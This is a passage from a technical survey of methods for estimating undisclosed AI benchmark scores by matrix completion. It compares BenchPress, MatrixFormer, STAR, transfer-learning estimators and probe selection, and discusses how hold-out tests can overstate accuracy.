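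The residual term adds nothing in this example because the first three models differ only in their general level. Now suppose the fourth model scores 88.1 on A and 50 on B, which are logits of 2 and 0. On average it is still 0.5 logits above the other models, so the simple calculation again gives 37.8 on C. But it is 0.5 better on A than its general level suggests, and 0.5 worse on B. How well it should do on C depends on whether C is more like A or B.

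Suppose the scores of other models in a larger matrix give one factor a loading of 1 on A and −1 on B. With the loadings fixed, the alternating step gives the model a factor value of ∑vr/(∑v² + 0.1), where v is the loading and r is the residual on each evaluation. Here that is (1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5))/(1 + 1 + 0.1), or about 0.48, compared with 0.5 without the penalty. The estimate for C rises by 0.48 logits to 49.4 if C's loading is 1, and falls to 27.4 if it is −1. The 22-point difference comes entirely from C's loading, which the algorithm has to learn from other models' scores on C.

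Only the residual, not the offsets, could adjust the estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's missing HLE score for Astra's relatively low result on the exam.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's results also show roughly how much each part contributes on real data. Guessing the column average, with logits, gave a median error of 15.56% of the true score. Their "model average" baseline, which is BenchPress without the residual according to the formula in their appendix, lowered this to 11.83%. Adding the two factors lowered it to 7.77%.

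### How BenchPress compares with other methods

Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined seven ways of transforming the scores with twelve prediction methods, for a total of 84 configurations. In each test they hid half of every model's scores and predicted them from the rest of the matrix. Repeating this with different random splits gave about 20,000 predictions per configuration. BenchPress had a median absolute error of 4.63 points, less than half the 10.04 points for guessing the column average. Here are some of the other methods, all with logits:

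| Method | Median error (% of true score) | Hidden scores it could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on similar models | 7.75 | 72% |
| BenchPress | 7.77 | 100% |
| Regression on similar evaluations | 7.95 | 79% |
| Soft-Impute | 8.49 | 100% |
| Small neural network | 9.65 | 100% |
| Nuclear norm minimisation | 10.97 | 100% |
| Model average | 11.83 | 100% |
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | 13.07 | 100% |
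| Column average | 15.56 | 100% |

BenchPress's place near the top is unlikely to be luck. Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the comparison on their August 2026 matrix, and BenchPress had the lowest median absolute error, at 4.43 points. On matrices rebuilt from HELM and Every Eval Ever, its errors were 2.87 and 2.89 points, compared with 4.12 and 7.00 for guessing each evaluation's median. The smaller gain on HELM suggests that much of BenchPress's low error there comes from scores that are easy to guess anyway.

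Regression on similar evaluations is about as accurate as BenchPress on the cells that regression can predict. Those cells are probably the easier ones, so the table may overstate its accuracy. For each target evaluation, the method finds up to seven others that predict the target well, fits a straight line from each one and averages the predictions, with more weight on the better fits. It needs at least five models with scores on both evaluations in a pair, so it is a poor choice for rarely reported evaluations. It also leaves a cell blank if the model has no score on any usable predictor. Its main advantage is that a reader can trace an estimate to a few named evaluations and judge whether the connection makes sense. This makes it a good choice for estimating a single important cell when several similar evaluations are well reported.

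The test of how many factors to use relies on Soft-Impute. Soft-Impute fills the empty cells with starting values, finds the best rank-2 approximation to the whole matrix, replaces the filled-in values with those from the approximation, leaving the published scores unchanged, and repeats until the values stop changing. With the rank fixed, there is nothing else to tune, so it is a convenient way to check BenchPress's estimates.

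Nuclear norm minimisation is useful when there is no good way to choose the rank, because it doesn't need one in advance. It penalises the sum of the matrix's singular values (which measure the strength of each factor), and this pushes weak factors towards zero. The problem has no inferior local solutions, so random starting values aren't an issue. But the standard mathematical guarantees assume that the filled cells are scattered uniformly at random, which is clearly false for public scores. The method also did worse here than simpler ones.

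Probabilistic matrix factorisation treats factor values and loadings as draws from normal distributions. Zhao and colleagues use it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates hundreds of sets of factor values and loadings that are plausible given the published scores. Each set produces an estimate for an empty cell, and the spread of the estimates gives a margin of error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested a version that produces a single best fit, so the poor result in the table is not a fair measure of the full approach.

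The full approach has trouble with sparse data too. Zhao and colleagues found that it pulls models with few scores towards the average. With less than 10% of the cells filled, the standard version did worse than simply predicting the average. An unfiltered public matrix with 7.6% of its cells filled would be below that threshold. They improved the method by adding each model's size, its family, the component it uses to process images and other such information. They also found that it suited the problem better than two deep-learning methods, probably because deep learning needs more data. The full approach makes most sense for a fairly full matrix when the user needs an uncertainty estimate for every cell. However, these estimates don't account for the possibility that a developer withheld bad scores.

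Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, address the shortage of data by training a neural network, MatrixFormer, on more than a million artificial matrices with known structure and hidden cells. In some of these matrices, a cell's chance of being hidden depended on its value. The network has about 78 million parameters. Given a new matrix, it fills every gap in one pass without further fitting. It repeatedly updates its representation of each cell using the other cells in the same row and then those in the same column. For each gap, it outputs a probability distribution, and the mean serves as the estimate.

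Saha and colleagues tried MatrixFormer on four matrices of benchmark scores that Smola had released. They removed about a tenth of the models at a time, revealed the scores on up to 15 selected tasks for each, and predicted the others. For comparison they used Smola's own predictor, kernel ridge, which works from the correlations between evaluations. These are the errors with 15 selected tasks, in standard deviations of each task's scores:

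| Matrix | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Kernel ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smola's merged matrix | 31.1% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| An earlier BenchPress dataset | 33.8% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| MTEB (tests of text embeddings) | 77.3% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU by subject | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

MatrixFormer has a clear advantage on the two sparse matrices, which are closest to the problem of undisclosed results. However, kernel ridge was a weak competitor on the BenchPress data, where it did little better than guessing each column's average. Saha and colleagues didn't run the BenchPress algorithm, so it's unclear whether it or MatrixFormer is more accurate. They also left testing the reliability of MatrixFormer's probability distributions to future work. For now, MatrixFormer may be most useful for making a quick estimate, without tuning, to compare with that of an established method.

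### Asking a language model

A language model may have information about models and evaluations that isn't in the matrix. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this with GPT-5.5, using the same hidden scores as in their comparison of methods. For each one, they gave GPT-5.5 the target model's visible scores and five similar models' scores, including their results on the target evaluation. They chose the five models whose visible scores correlated most closely with the target model's. One version of the test used the real names of the models and evaluations, and the other used labels such as "Benchmark A".

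| Predictor | Names visible | Median absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 4.70 |
| BenchPress | no | 4.63 |

GPT-5.5 was much more accurate than BenchPress when given names, but this probably exaggerates how well it would predict undisclosed results. Every hidden score in the test was public, and many may have been in GPT-5.5's training data, so it could have reproduced memorized scores instead of predicting them. It normally couldn't do this for undisclosed scores because they haven't been published.

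Names can also help legitimately, because GPT-5.5 may have learned that a test is unusually hard or that a developer concentrated on coding. Such information would be just as useful for predicting an undisclosed score. The experiment doesn't separate it from memorised scores, so the real benefit of names is probably between zero and the full 1.2 points. A cleaner test would use only scores that appeared after GPT-5.5's training data ended.

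Without names, GPT-5.5, BenchPress and the best regressions all have median errors between 4.6 and 4.7 points, even though their procedures are quite different. This suggests that a better algorithm would improve little on these results using the same numbers. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the published scores, and reducing the rest may require outside information. BenchPress also needs much less computation than GPT-5.5, since it fits the matrix once to fill every gap, whereas GPT-5.5 has to generate an answer for each one.

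### Combining the matrix with outside evidence

*STAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a statistical estimate with evidence from documents. It searches Google, Hugging Face and arXiv for descriptions of the model and the evaluation. It converts the text into lists of numbers and adds these to a probabilistic factorisation, which produces an estimate and a margin of error. A language model, GPT-5.1 in the main experiments, then compares the estimate with scores from the same model family and from models of similar strength. It proposes a correction and a confidence between 0 and 1. STAR multiplies the correction by the confidence and adds the result to the statistical estimate to get the final estimate.

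In one STAR example, the factorisation gave the vision-language model InternVL3-78B a predicted score of 95.65 on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. An earlier model in the family had scored 88.4, and similar models had scored between 86.8 and 88.2. STAR lowered the estimate to 88.65, within 0.15 points of the true score. BenchPress uses information from related models only through its factors, whereas STAR can compare the estimate directly with the predecessor's score and explain the correction in words.

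Wang and colleagues tested STAR on 285 vision-language models and 28 evaluations. They used 194 models released before January 2025 as the reference set and hid 95% of the scores of 91 newer models, which left an average of 1.4 known scores for each. These are the mean absolute errors, which are not directly comparable with BenchPress's median errors on a different matrix:

| Method | Mean absolute error (points) |
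|---|---|
| Language model with evaluation descriptions only | 16.55 |
| Average of the model's and the evaluation's mean scores | 9.74 |
| Probabilistic factorisation | 8.18 |
| Factorisation with text descriptions | 6.47 |
| STAR | 5.69 |

The text descriptions and the language model both seem to help, but the comparison with the plain factorisation overstates their contribution. Wang and colleagues also build STAR up one component at a time and report the average of two error measures at each step. The plain factorisation in the main comparison has an error of 10.50, while STAR's own factorisation, without any text, has an error of 9.00. Adding the descriptions lowers this to 8.21, and the language model's corrections lower it to 7.22. So nearly half of the total improvement of 3.28 comes from differences between the two factorisations, not from the descriptions or the language model.

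Outside evidence is most useful when a model has very few scores. On a combined measure of accuracy and ranking, the language model's corrections added 1.00 points when 40% of the newer models' scores were hidden and 3.05 points when 95% were hidden. A frontier model with thirty published scores would probably benefit much less than one with one or two.

Wang and colleagues took more care than most to keep the language model from seeing the answers. They give GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff as September 2024, before the release of any model they tested, and they turned off its web search. The retrieved documents are a bigger risk, because STAR's own search covers the eight days after a model's release, when developers publish most of their scores. The results therefore depend on a filter that removes every score from the text. When they ran STAR without retrieved documents, the language model's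 corrections made the estimates worse than those from the factorisation with text descriptions.

They also removed all evaluations of one kind, such as mathematics or reading text in images, from the reference data. On the same scale of two combined measures, the plain factorisation's average error rose to 43.95. Adding text descriptions reduced it only to 42.55, while STAR's average error was 16.60. A factorisation learns an evaluation's loadings from the scores in that evaluation's column, so an empty column provides almost no information about them.

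## Using a second matrix when a whole model or evaluation is missing

When an evaluation's column is almost or completely empty, its loadings have to come from somewhere else, and the options depend on which scores exist:

| Published scores on the evaluation | Where the loadings can come from |
|---|---|
| A few, under the protocol of interest | A regression on the factor values of the models that have scores |
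| None under that protocol, but some under another | A second matrix that includes the evaluation |
| None anywhere | Only a description of the evaluation |

If a new model has three published scores, a forecaster can estimate its factor values by regressing those scores on the three evaluations' loadings. If the developer published no scores, an independent tester's table may still include the model. For an unreleased model, the forecaster has only the family name and whatever else the developer has disclosed.

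### Evaluations with a few scores

Suppose three models have general-capability factor values of 1, 2 and 3, and logit scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 on a rarely reported evaluation. The line through these points has a slope of 0.7, which is the evaluation's loading, and an intercept of −0.5. A fourth model with a factor value of 2.5 should score 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 1.25 logits, or 77.7%. BenchPress's filter would remove this evaluation because it has fewer than eight scores, but a forecaster can fit BenchPress without it and fit the line afterwards.

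Real scores don't fall exactly on a line, and a handful of them can't support a complicated regression. A regression with two factors and an intercept has three numbers to estimate, so five scores leave little data to average out the noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted a separate line for each predictor for the same reason, because many pairs of evaluations had only 5 to 12 models in common. With five scores or fewer, using only the general-capability factor is probably safer.

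### Why an empty column needs a second matrix

If nobody has published a score on an evaluation, doubling its loadings changes the estimates in its column but doesn't affect the fit to any published score. The published scores therefore can't determine its loadings.

*Optimal Transfer Learning for Missing Not-at-Random Matrix Completion* (Jalan, Jedra and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for target matrices in which some rows and columns are completely empty. If every row and column has at least a 1% chance of being empty, no method can guarantee an average squared error below a fixed multiple of dσ², however large the matrix is. Here d is the number of factors and σ² is the variance of the noise.

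Their solution is to use a source matrix that covers the same rows and columns, and to assume that the two matrices share their factors. For two factors, the source score is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, where u and v are again the factor values and loadings. The target score is allowed to combine the same numbers differently:

θ₁₁u₁v₁ + θ₁₂u₁v₂ + θ₂₁u₂v₁ + θ₂₂u₂v₂

If θ₁₁ and θ₂₂ are 1 and the other two are 0, the target is identical to the source. A larger θ₁₁ means that the first factor matters more under the target protocol, and setting all but θ₁₁ to 0 removes the second factor. The θ's are the same for every model and evaluation, so scores in one column can help predict another. Because no choice of θ's can represent an ability that affects target scores but not source scores, the method assumes that no such ability exists. Jalan and colleagues call this assumption a shared subspace.

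### The three-step estimator

The first step is to fit a low-rank model to the source matrix, which gives factor values for every model and loadings for every evaluation. The second step uses least squares to find the θ's that best reproduce the available target scores. A model with d factors has d² θ's, so two factors require only four, however many models and evaluations there are. The third step is to put the θ's into the formula above for every empty target cell.

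Here is an example with one factor, so that there is only one θ to estimate. The source gives three models factor values of 1, 2 and 3, and two evaluations loadings of 1 and 2. In the target, model 2 has a score of 1.7 on evaluation 1, and model 3 has a score of 2.3. Nobody has a target score on evaluation 2, and model 1 has no target scores at all. (The units are arbitrary.)

The source scores for the two known cells are 2 × 1 = 2 and 3 × 1 = 3. The least-squares multiplier is

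θ = (2 × 1.7 + 3 × 2.3) / (2² + 3²) = 10.3 / 13 = 0.79

so target scores are about 79% of source scores. This fills in the whole target matrix:

| Model | Evaluation 1 | Evaluation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.58 (observed: 1.7) | 3.17 |
| 3 | 2.38 (observed: 2.3) | 4.75 |

The estimate of 4.75 for model 3 on evaluation 2 depends on the multiplier being the same for both evaluations. If the new protocol halved scores on evaluation 2, the correct score would be 3, but the two known scores would be the same.

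With more factors, the target scores also need to be more varied. In a two-factor model, scores on a single evaluation can determine only two combinations of the four θ's, even if the scores come from hundreds of AI models. The forecaster needs target scores on at least two evaluations with different kinds of loadings, from at least two AI models with different kinds of factor values.

### What limits the accuracy

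Jalan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the squared error of the worst estimate in the target matrix. It applies when the researcher chooses which r models and c evaluations to measure, using a method described below, and it holds with high probability:

squared error ≤ C × [d²σ² log(m + n) / (r × c) + d²ε²‖Q‖²]

Here m and n are the numbers of models and evaluations in the full matrix, and C is a constant.

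The first term comes from noise in the target scores. Measuring twice as many models on twice as many evaluations gives four times as many scores and cuts this term to a quarter. Jalan and colleagues also prove that the worst-case squared error of any estimator is at least a constant times d²σ²/(r × c), so no method could do much better in the worst case.

The second term comes from errors in the source. ε is the largest error in any model's or evaluation's source features, and ‖Q‖ measures the size of the target matrix's strongest factor. This term doesn't contain r or c, so only better source data can reduce it, however many target scores there are. If the source has only two noisy scores for a model, that model's factor values will be poor, and so will its target estimates.

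The limit can help a forecaster decide whether to look for more target scores or a better source, but it isn't usable as a margin of error for AI scores. The value of C is unknown, and the theorem requires r and c to be at least 20d log(m + n). For a matrix the size of BenchPress's, with 84 models, 133 evaluations and two factors, that is about 215 draws of models and 215 of evaluations. Repeated draws count toward these totals, but the researcher would have to test the same models on the same evaluations many times.

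If the models and evaluations with target scores are chosen at random, the limit is looser when a factor is concentrated in a few rows or columns. For example, if only three of 133 evaluations measure a skill strongly, a random handful of target evaluations will probably include none of them, and the θ's for that skill will be little more than guesses.

### Tests on biological data

Jalan and colleagues' experiments on real data use gene-expression and metabolic measurements, not AI scores. In the first, the rows are 31 patients with sepsis, the columns are 300 genes, and each entry is a gene's activity in one patient. Day 1 of the study is the source and day 2 is the target. The second uses 251 × 251 matrices that count how often two substances take part in the same chemical reaction, with one species of bacteria as the source and another as the target. The researchers hid rows and columns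 of the target and tried to recover them.

On the gene data, their method had a lower worst-case error than an earlier transfer method, and it did about equally well whether they chose the rows and columns deliberately or at random. On the metabolic data, where a few substances dominate, it worked well with deliberate choice but had a very poor worst-case error with random choice. They also simulated matrices with hidden groups of similar rows and columns, and kept about 10% of the rows and 10% of the columns. Their method's mean squared error was 0.040 with random choice, compared with 0.134 for the earlier transfer method and 0.305 for a method that used no source.

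These conditions are much easier than those for AI scores, because the source matrix was complete in every experiment, while public matrices of frontier models have many gaps. No published study seems to have applied the estimator to AI scores. Saha and colleagues predict the scores of models that are new to MatrixFormer, but they first reveal some of each model's scores in the same matrix, so they are still completing a single matrix.

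### Source and target matrices for AI scores

The most natural pair would be two tables of the same models and evaluations under different protocols, such as Artificial Analysis's own test results as the source and developers' reported scores as the target. The two can differ by several points, as they do for Claude Fable 5.1 on HLE. If Artificial Analysis has an HLE score for GPT-5.6 Sol, a forecaster could use the other models to learn how the two protocols are related and then convert Sol's score. However, OpenAI's column has only four scores, three of them for Claude models, so a forecaster could learn little from it about the conversion for OpenAI's models.

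The source and target could also be Epoch AI's original and corrected versions of FrontierMath, or results with and without tools. But the source must contain every model and evaluation that the forecaster wants to predict. A developer's private test usually appears in no public table, so a second matrix helps only if some public test is similar enough to stand in for it.

The shared-subspace assumption can fail, for example, when the target protocol adds something new, such as Claude Fable 5's refusals on biology and chemistry questions. If the source scores came from models without these safeguards, factors fitted to those scores would contain no information about refusals.

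A harness can also affect models differently, as it did the two Claude models that Batzner and colleagues compared. One factor gives a single multiplier, which can't raise one model's score and lower another's. A second factor makes this possible, but only if the models' factor values happen to differ in the right way.

Ratios are also unreliable when scores are close to the maximum. The harness that took GPT-6 Astra to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 multiplied its score by 1.6. Because the score could hardly have gone higher, that ratio is a poor guide to how much the harness would help a weaker model. Converting scores to logits first reduces this problem, but small changes in a score so close to 100% then change its logit a lot.

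An empty column also has no average for BenchPress to add back at the end, so the forecaster has to estimate one from the source. If the new protocol makes this evaluation much harder for every model, all the estimates in the column will be too high.

### Selective publication is outside the guarantee

Jalan and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover developers who withhold bad results, because in their setup, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on its value. The phrase "Missing Not-at-Random" in their title refers to whole rows and columns being missing, rather than individual cells being missing independently. In one version of the setup, each row and column is missing at random, independently of the others. In the other, the researcher chooses the rows and columns before seeing any target scores.

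In the example above, suppose a developer had also tested model 1 on evaluation 1 but hadn't published the score of 0.3. With all three scores, the multiplier would be 10.6/14 = 0.76, and the estimate for model 3 on evaluation 2 would be 4.54 instead of 4.75. More scores that developers had selected in the same way would make the estimate more stable, but it would still be too high.

*Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (2026) comes closer to this problem by modeling the probability that each cell is visible as a second low-rank matrix, whose row and column factors can overlap with those of the scores. This could represent a developer who publishes more results for strong models. It is less clear whether it could represent one who withholds a single surprisingly bad result for a strong model, because the factors alone would predict a good score for that cell.

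### Using several sources

Jalan and colleagues use a single source, but public AI scores come from many leaderboards. In *Transfer Learning for Matrix Completion*, Liu, Xie and Weng (2025) pool the target scores with those from all the sources and fit one low-rank matrix to the pooled scores. This matrix is biased towards the sources, so they then use the target scores alone to estimate a correction, which they also push towards low rank.

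The method works when the source and target scores are close. It also requires every target cell to have some chance of being observed, so it isn't designed for columns that are certain to be empty. In the example, evaluation 2 has no target scores with which to correct the estimate for model 3, so the estimate would stay near the source score of 6. Jalan and colleagues' method lowers it to 4.75 by applying what it learned from evaluation 1.

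Liu and colleagues also give a test for choosing sources. They hide part of the target data, predict it from the rest and record the error. They then complete each source separately and measure how well it predicts the target scores. They keep a source only if its error isn't much higher than the error from the target data alone. A forecaster could use this test to check whether HELM is a good source for developers' scores, though only for evaluations that have some scores in both.

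In *Representational Transfer Learning for Matrix Completion*, He, Li and colleagues (2024) consider it unrealistic in many applications to expect source and target values to be nearly equal. Like Jalan and colleagues, they assume shared factors instead. They estimate each source matrix, correct the estimates for bias, combine their factors and then fit a small regression to the target scores. Including more factors makes the combined set more likely to cover all the target's factors, but it also adds coefficients to the regression. They warn that unsuitable sources can make the estimates much worse than using no source, and include a procedure for avoiding such sources. Their theory assumes that the available target scores are scattered uniformly at random, so it doesn't cover empty columns or selective publication either.

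### Which scores to measure next

Someone who can run a few tests under the target protocol should favor cells with large factor values and loadings, because the multiplier has a large effect there compared with the noise. In the one-factor example, the variance of the estimated multiplier is σ² divided by the sum of the squared source scores in the measured cells. The two known cells give σ²/13. Measuring only model 3 on evaluation 2, where the source score is 6, would give σ²/36, so that one test would be almost three times as informative as both existing scores together.

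G-optimal design extends this idea to several factors by dividing the measurements so that the largest prediction uncertainty is as small as possible. For a model with factor values a, the uncertainty is proportional to aᵀM⁻¹a, where M is the average of aaᵀ over the models chosen for testing. With a coding factor and a mathematics factor, for example, the design would include some models that are extreme in coding and some that are extreme in mathematics.

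Jalan and colleagues prove that if optimal designs are found separately for the models and the evaluations, testing every chosen model on every chosen evaluation is an optimal design for the pairs. An outside evaluator with time for twelve tests could pick three models and four evaluations this way, before seeing any target scores. However, the design ignores what each test costs and assumes the source features are accurate. If a model looks extreme only because its few source scores are noisy, measurements will be wasted on it.

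For a new model, a forecaster may want a probe set, a small group of evaluations whose scores help to predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos build one greedily. They try every evaluation as the first probe, keep the one that gives BenchPress the lowest error over the whole matrix, and then repeat this for the second probe and so on. These are the first five they chose:

| Candidates | Probe set | Median absolute error (points) |
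|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation | GPQA Diamond, HLE, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 |
| Low-cost evaluations only | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 |

The low-cost set is only slightly worse, apparently because many of the most informative evaluations are cheap. HLE is the second pick in the unrestricted set, so estimates of a model's other scores are probably less accurate when its developer leaves HLE out. Later picks sometimes include near-duplicates, such as the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos think the second contest mainly averages out noise. They chose and scored the probe sets on the same matrix, which makes the errors look smaller than they would be on new models. They recommend repeating the selection whenever the matrix changes.

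Smola selects probes from the correlations between evaluations and tests them on models not used in the selection. He recommends facility location, a method named after the problem of placing facilities so that every customer is near one. How well an evaluation is covered depends on how strongly it correlates with its best match among the chosen probes. At each step, the method adds the probe that most increases total coverage. If the candidates include three nearly identical chemistry tests, it picks only one, because a second would add little coverage.

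This kind of diminishing return is called submodularity, and it guarantees that the greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The guarantee applies to coverage calculated from the estimated correlations, not to the accuracy of the predictions. In an earlier version of his paper, Smola recommended choosing probes by mutual information, which measures how much the chosen scores reveal about the others. He has withdrawn that advice because the method tends to select evaluations that are easy to predict from the others instead of those most useful for predicting them.

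Here is how five probes performed on his four main matrices. The numbers show the share of the variance in the remaining scores that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average:

| Matrix | Cells filled | Facility location | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU by subject | 100% | 0.919 | 0.890 |
| MTEB | 77.3% | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| Nine merged leaderboards | 31.2% | 0.614 | 0.563 |
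| An earlier BenchPress dataset | 33.8% | 0.053 | 0.120 |

Only the difference on MMLU is statistically significant. On the BenchPress data, none of the six methods Smola tested did significantly better than random selection, because too few models have scores in common to estimate the correlations well. One method, which picks the probes that should explain the most variance, was estimated to explain 75.6% of it with five probes, but did worse than guessing the averages.

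This seems to contradict Zeng and Papailiopoulos, whose probe sets were clearly better than random ones. The two studies used different data versions, prediction methods and error measures, so they aren't directly comparable. But Smola points out that Zeng and Papailiopoulos's rule, applied to his prediction method, is the same one that failed so badly here. Part of their probe sets' advantage may therefore come from choosing and scoring them on the same data. For a sparse matrix of frontier models, the evidence that careful selection helps is weak, and cost may be a better reason to prefer one probe to another.

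When tests differ in price, Smola's method can divide the gain in coverage by the cost. On MMLU, with a budget of 1% of the questions, the probes chosen this way explained 83.6% of the variance, compared with 37.3% when the method ignored cost and 70.7% when probes were chosen at random. But when Smola left a group of evaluations out of the selection, the chosen probes predicted that group no better than random ones. So there is no particular reason to expect probes chosen using public evaluations to predict a private one better than random probes would.

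### Evaluations with no scores anywhere

When an evaluation has no scores in any table, a language model can guess how hard it is from a description. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models. For each result, they described the task, the data, the scoring rule and the prompting method, leaving out the dataset's name and all scores. They then asked other language models and a small group of researchers to predict the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

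| Predictor | Mean absolute error, 2023–2024 results | Mean absolute error, 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all results | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |

GPT-5's mean error was almost 15 points, much better than guessing the average. The seven language processing and machine learning researchers predicted 20 results each, with a mean error of 19.6 points. Descriptions are clearly a poor substitute for scores, although BenchPress's median errors aren't directly comparable with these means.

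GPT-5's error was about the same for results from 2025, after its training data ended, so memory probably doesn't explain most of its success. As a stricter test, Park and colleagues collected 79 results from papers that had just appeared in September 2025 and asked for predictions before search engines could index the papers. GPT-5's error was 15.0 points, or 14.0 with web search, compared with 25.5 for the average. Search can find the answers to older results. In an early trial, GPT-5's built-in search made it possible to identify about 70% of the papers containing the answers, so Park and colleagues replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers.

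They consider the predictions good enough to tell an evaluation where a model would score 40 to 50 from one where it would score about 80, but not to tell 73.2 from 74.0. GPT-5 was more reliable when it only had to predict which of two parts of the same dataset would get the higher score. The study covers just two models, so it provides little evidence about differences between models. A forecaster might use such a prediction as the starting average for an empty column, and use the score matrix to judge which models are likely to score above or below it.

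Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLens*, address the harder case where both the model and the evaluation are new. They trained a neural network on 1.62 million results for about 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets, using names, descriptions, model sizes and model families. During training they randomly hid the identities of models and datasets, so the network had to learn to predict results from the other information. They tested it on 375 models and 609 datasets that they had kept out of the training data.

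Past results mattered even for new datasets. When Cai and colleagues looked for models suited to MMMU, a test of reasoning about images and text, matching descriptions alone found models that couldn't do the task, while ModelLens, which had also learned from scores, found strong ones. But ModelLens is designed to rank models rather than predict their scores, because datasets score results on different scales. It might suggest that an undisclosed model would come third on a new evaluation, but turning that rank into a score would require published scores from some of the models ranked near it.

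## Testing the accuracy of the predictions

Researchers usually check matrix completion with a hold-out test, in which they hide some published scores and predict them from the rest. The difficulty depends on which scores they hide. A single missing score is fairly easy to estimate when the model has thirty others, but much harder when the model has just come out and is stronger than every earlier one.

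### Hiding scattered scores

In the easiest test, the researcher hides a few scattered scores and leaves the rest of the matrix visible. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a similar test on 23 evaluations with at least 30 scores each. For one evaluation at a time, they hid ten scores and kept all the scores on the other evaluations. BenchPress's median absolute error was 4.69 points when 20 other scores on the evaluation were visible, and 5.83 points when only five were.

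The 4.63-point error comes from their main test, which is harder because they hid half of every model's scores at once. The average model has 31 scores, so about 15 stayed visible. To choose settings, they ran an inner round in which they also hid about half of the visible scores. That left seven or eight per model, and the error rose only to 5.20 points. A fairly small number of scores per model therefore seems to be enough to get most of the accuracy, at least when the matrix also contains other models from the same period.

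Half of the errors are larger than the median, and some are much larger. The typical error for the hardest model is about 40 times that for the easiest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked how often the median error stayed below 15% of the true score. It did for 74 of the 84 models, but for only 35 of the 49 evaluations they examined this way. (Percentages look bad when scores are low, since an error of one point is half of a score of 2.)

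### Hiding new models

Hiding scores at random leaves a model's close relatives in the matrix, such as GPT-5 nano for GPT-5 mini. A forecaster often has no such relative for a new model.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos dealt with this problem by removing the newest 17 models as a block when they checked the number of factors. However, they used Soft-Impute for that check and plotted the errors without reporting the numbers, so it gives little information about BenchPress's accuracy. In another test, they sorted the 84 models by release date into three groups and predicted the newest group's other scores after revealing three per model. Errors were significantly lower when they trained BenchPress on the middle group than on the oldest, so an out-of-date matrix gives worse estimates for new models.

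The strictest test of BenchPress covers 27 models, released between January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) and November 2025 (GPT-5.1). For each one, BenchPress was trained only on models released earlier, 23 for DeepSeek-R1 and 59 for GPT-5.1. It then received one, five or ten of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and predicted the others. The median error for the typical model was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

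The rule for selecting models was fixed before the errors were examined, so the models probably weren't cherry-picked. But a model needed more than 20 published scores to qualify, so the test leaves out models whose developers publish few scores.

### Revealed scores count as perfect predictions

The figure of 2.57 points greatly understates the prediction error, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. They state this, but it is easy to miss.

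Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores. When ten are revealed, their errors are zero by construction, so the median, the eleventh-smallest error, is the smallest error among the eleven hidden scores. BenchPress's reported error for this model is 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, so ten zeros affect its median much less, and its reported error is 5.7 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't print errors on the hidden scores alone for this test. Their results for each model do allow a rough correction, on the assumption that the errors follow a normal distribution:

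| Scores revealed | Reported median error (points) | Rough median error on hidden scores alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 5.5 |

On this estimate, going from five revealed scores to ten improves the predictions by about half a point rather than more than two. Large errors are more common in real data than in a normal distribution, so the true figures could be a little higher. The code is public, so anyone can calculate them exactly.

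The accuracy test excludes hidden scores for which BenchPress has no finite estimate. These are probably scores on evaluations with no results from earlier models, which are often the ones a forecaster wants.

The probe-set errors of 3.93 and 4.55 points have the same problem to a smaller degree. Five probes cover at most 420 of the 2,604 scores, so at most 16% of the errors are zero by construction. The scoring rule may also lead the procedure to select widely reported evaluations as probes, because revealing one turns more errors into zeros and lowers the median even if it is no better at predicting the other evaluations.

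### Predicting scores before publication

The most convincing test is to predict a score before anyone publishes it, then compare the prediction with the published score. In a hold-out test, the researchers already have the answers when they design the method. For example, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose to use two factors based on the same matrix they used to measure BenchPress's error.

Nobody seems to have published such a test for a matrix of frontier models. Park and colleagues came closest when they predicted 79 results reported in papers that had only just appeared. *Look Before you Leap* (2025) calls this streaming prediction. But the predictions were based on descriptions of the evaluations, so their average error of about 15 points doesn't show how well matrix completion would do.

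The two released versions of the BenchPress data would make a reasonable substitute. A researcher could fit BenchPress to the May 2026 matrix and compare its estimates with the scores added in August. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead repeated their hold-out test within the August matrix. The researcher would also need to check publication dates, because some of the August additions may be older results that the May collection missed.

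### Ranking models

Many users only want to know which of two models is better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the half-hidden matrix to test this too. For each evaluation, they took all pairs of models with at least one hidden score and checked whether BenchPress put the two in the right order:

| Minimum difference in true scores (points) | Pairs | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| none (ties excluded) | 589,830 | 83.8% |
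| 1 | 561,283 | 86.3% |
| 2 | 531,498 | 88.0% |
| 5 | 454,090 | 92.1% |

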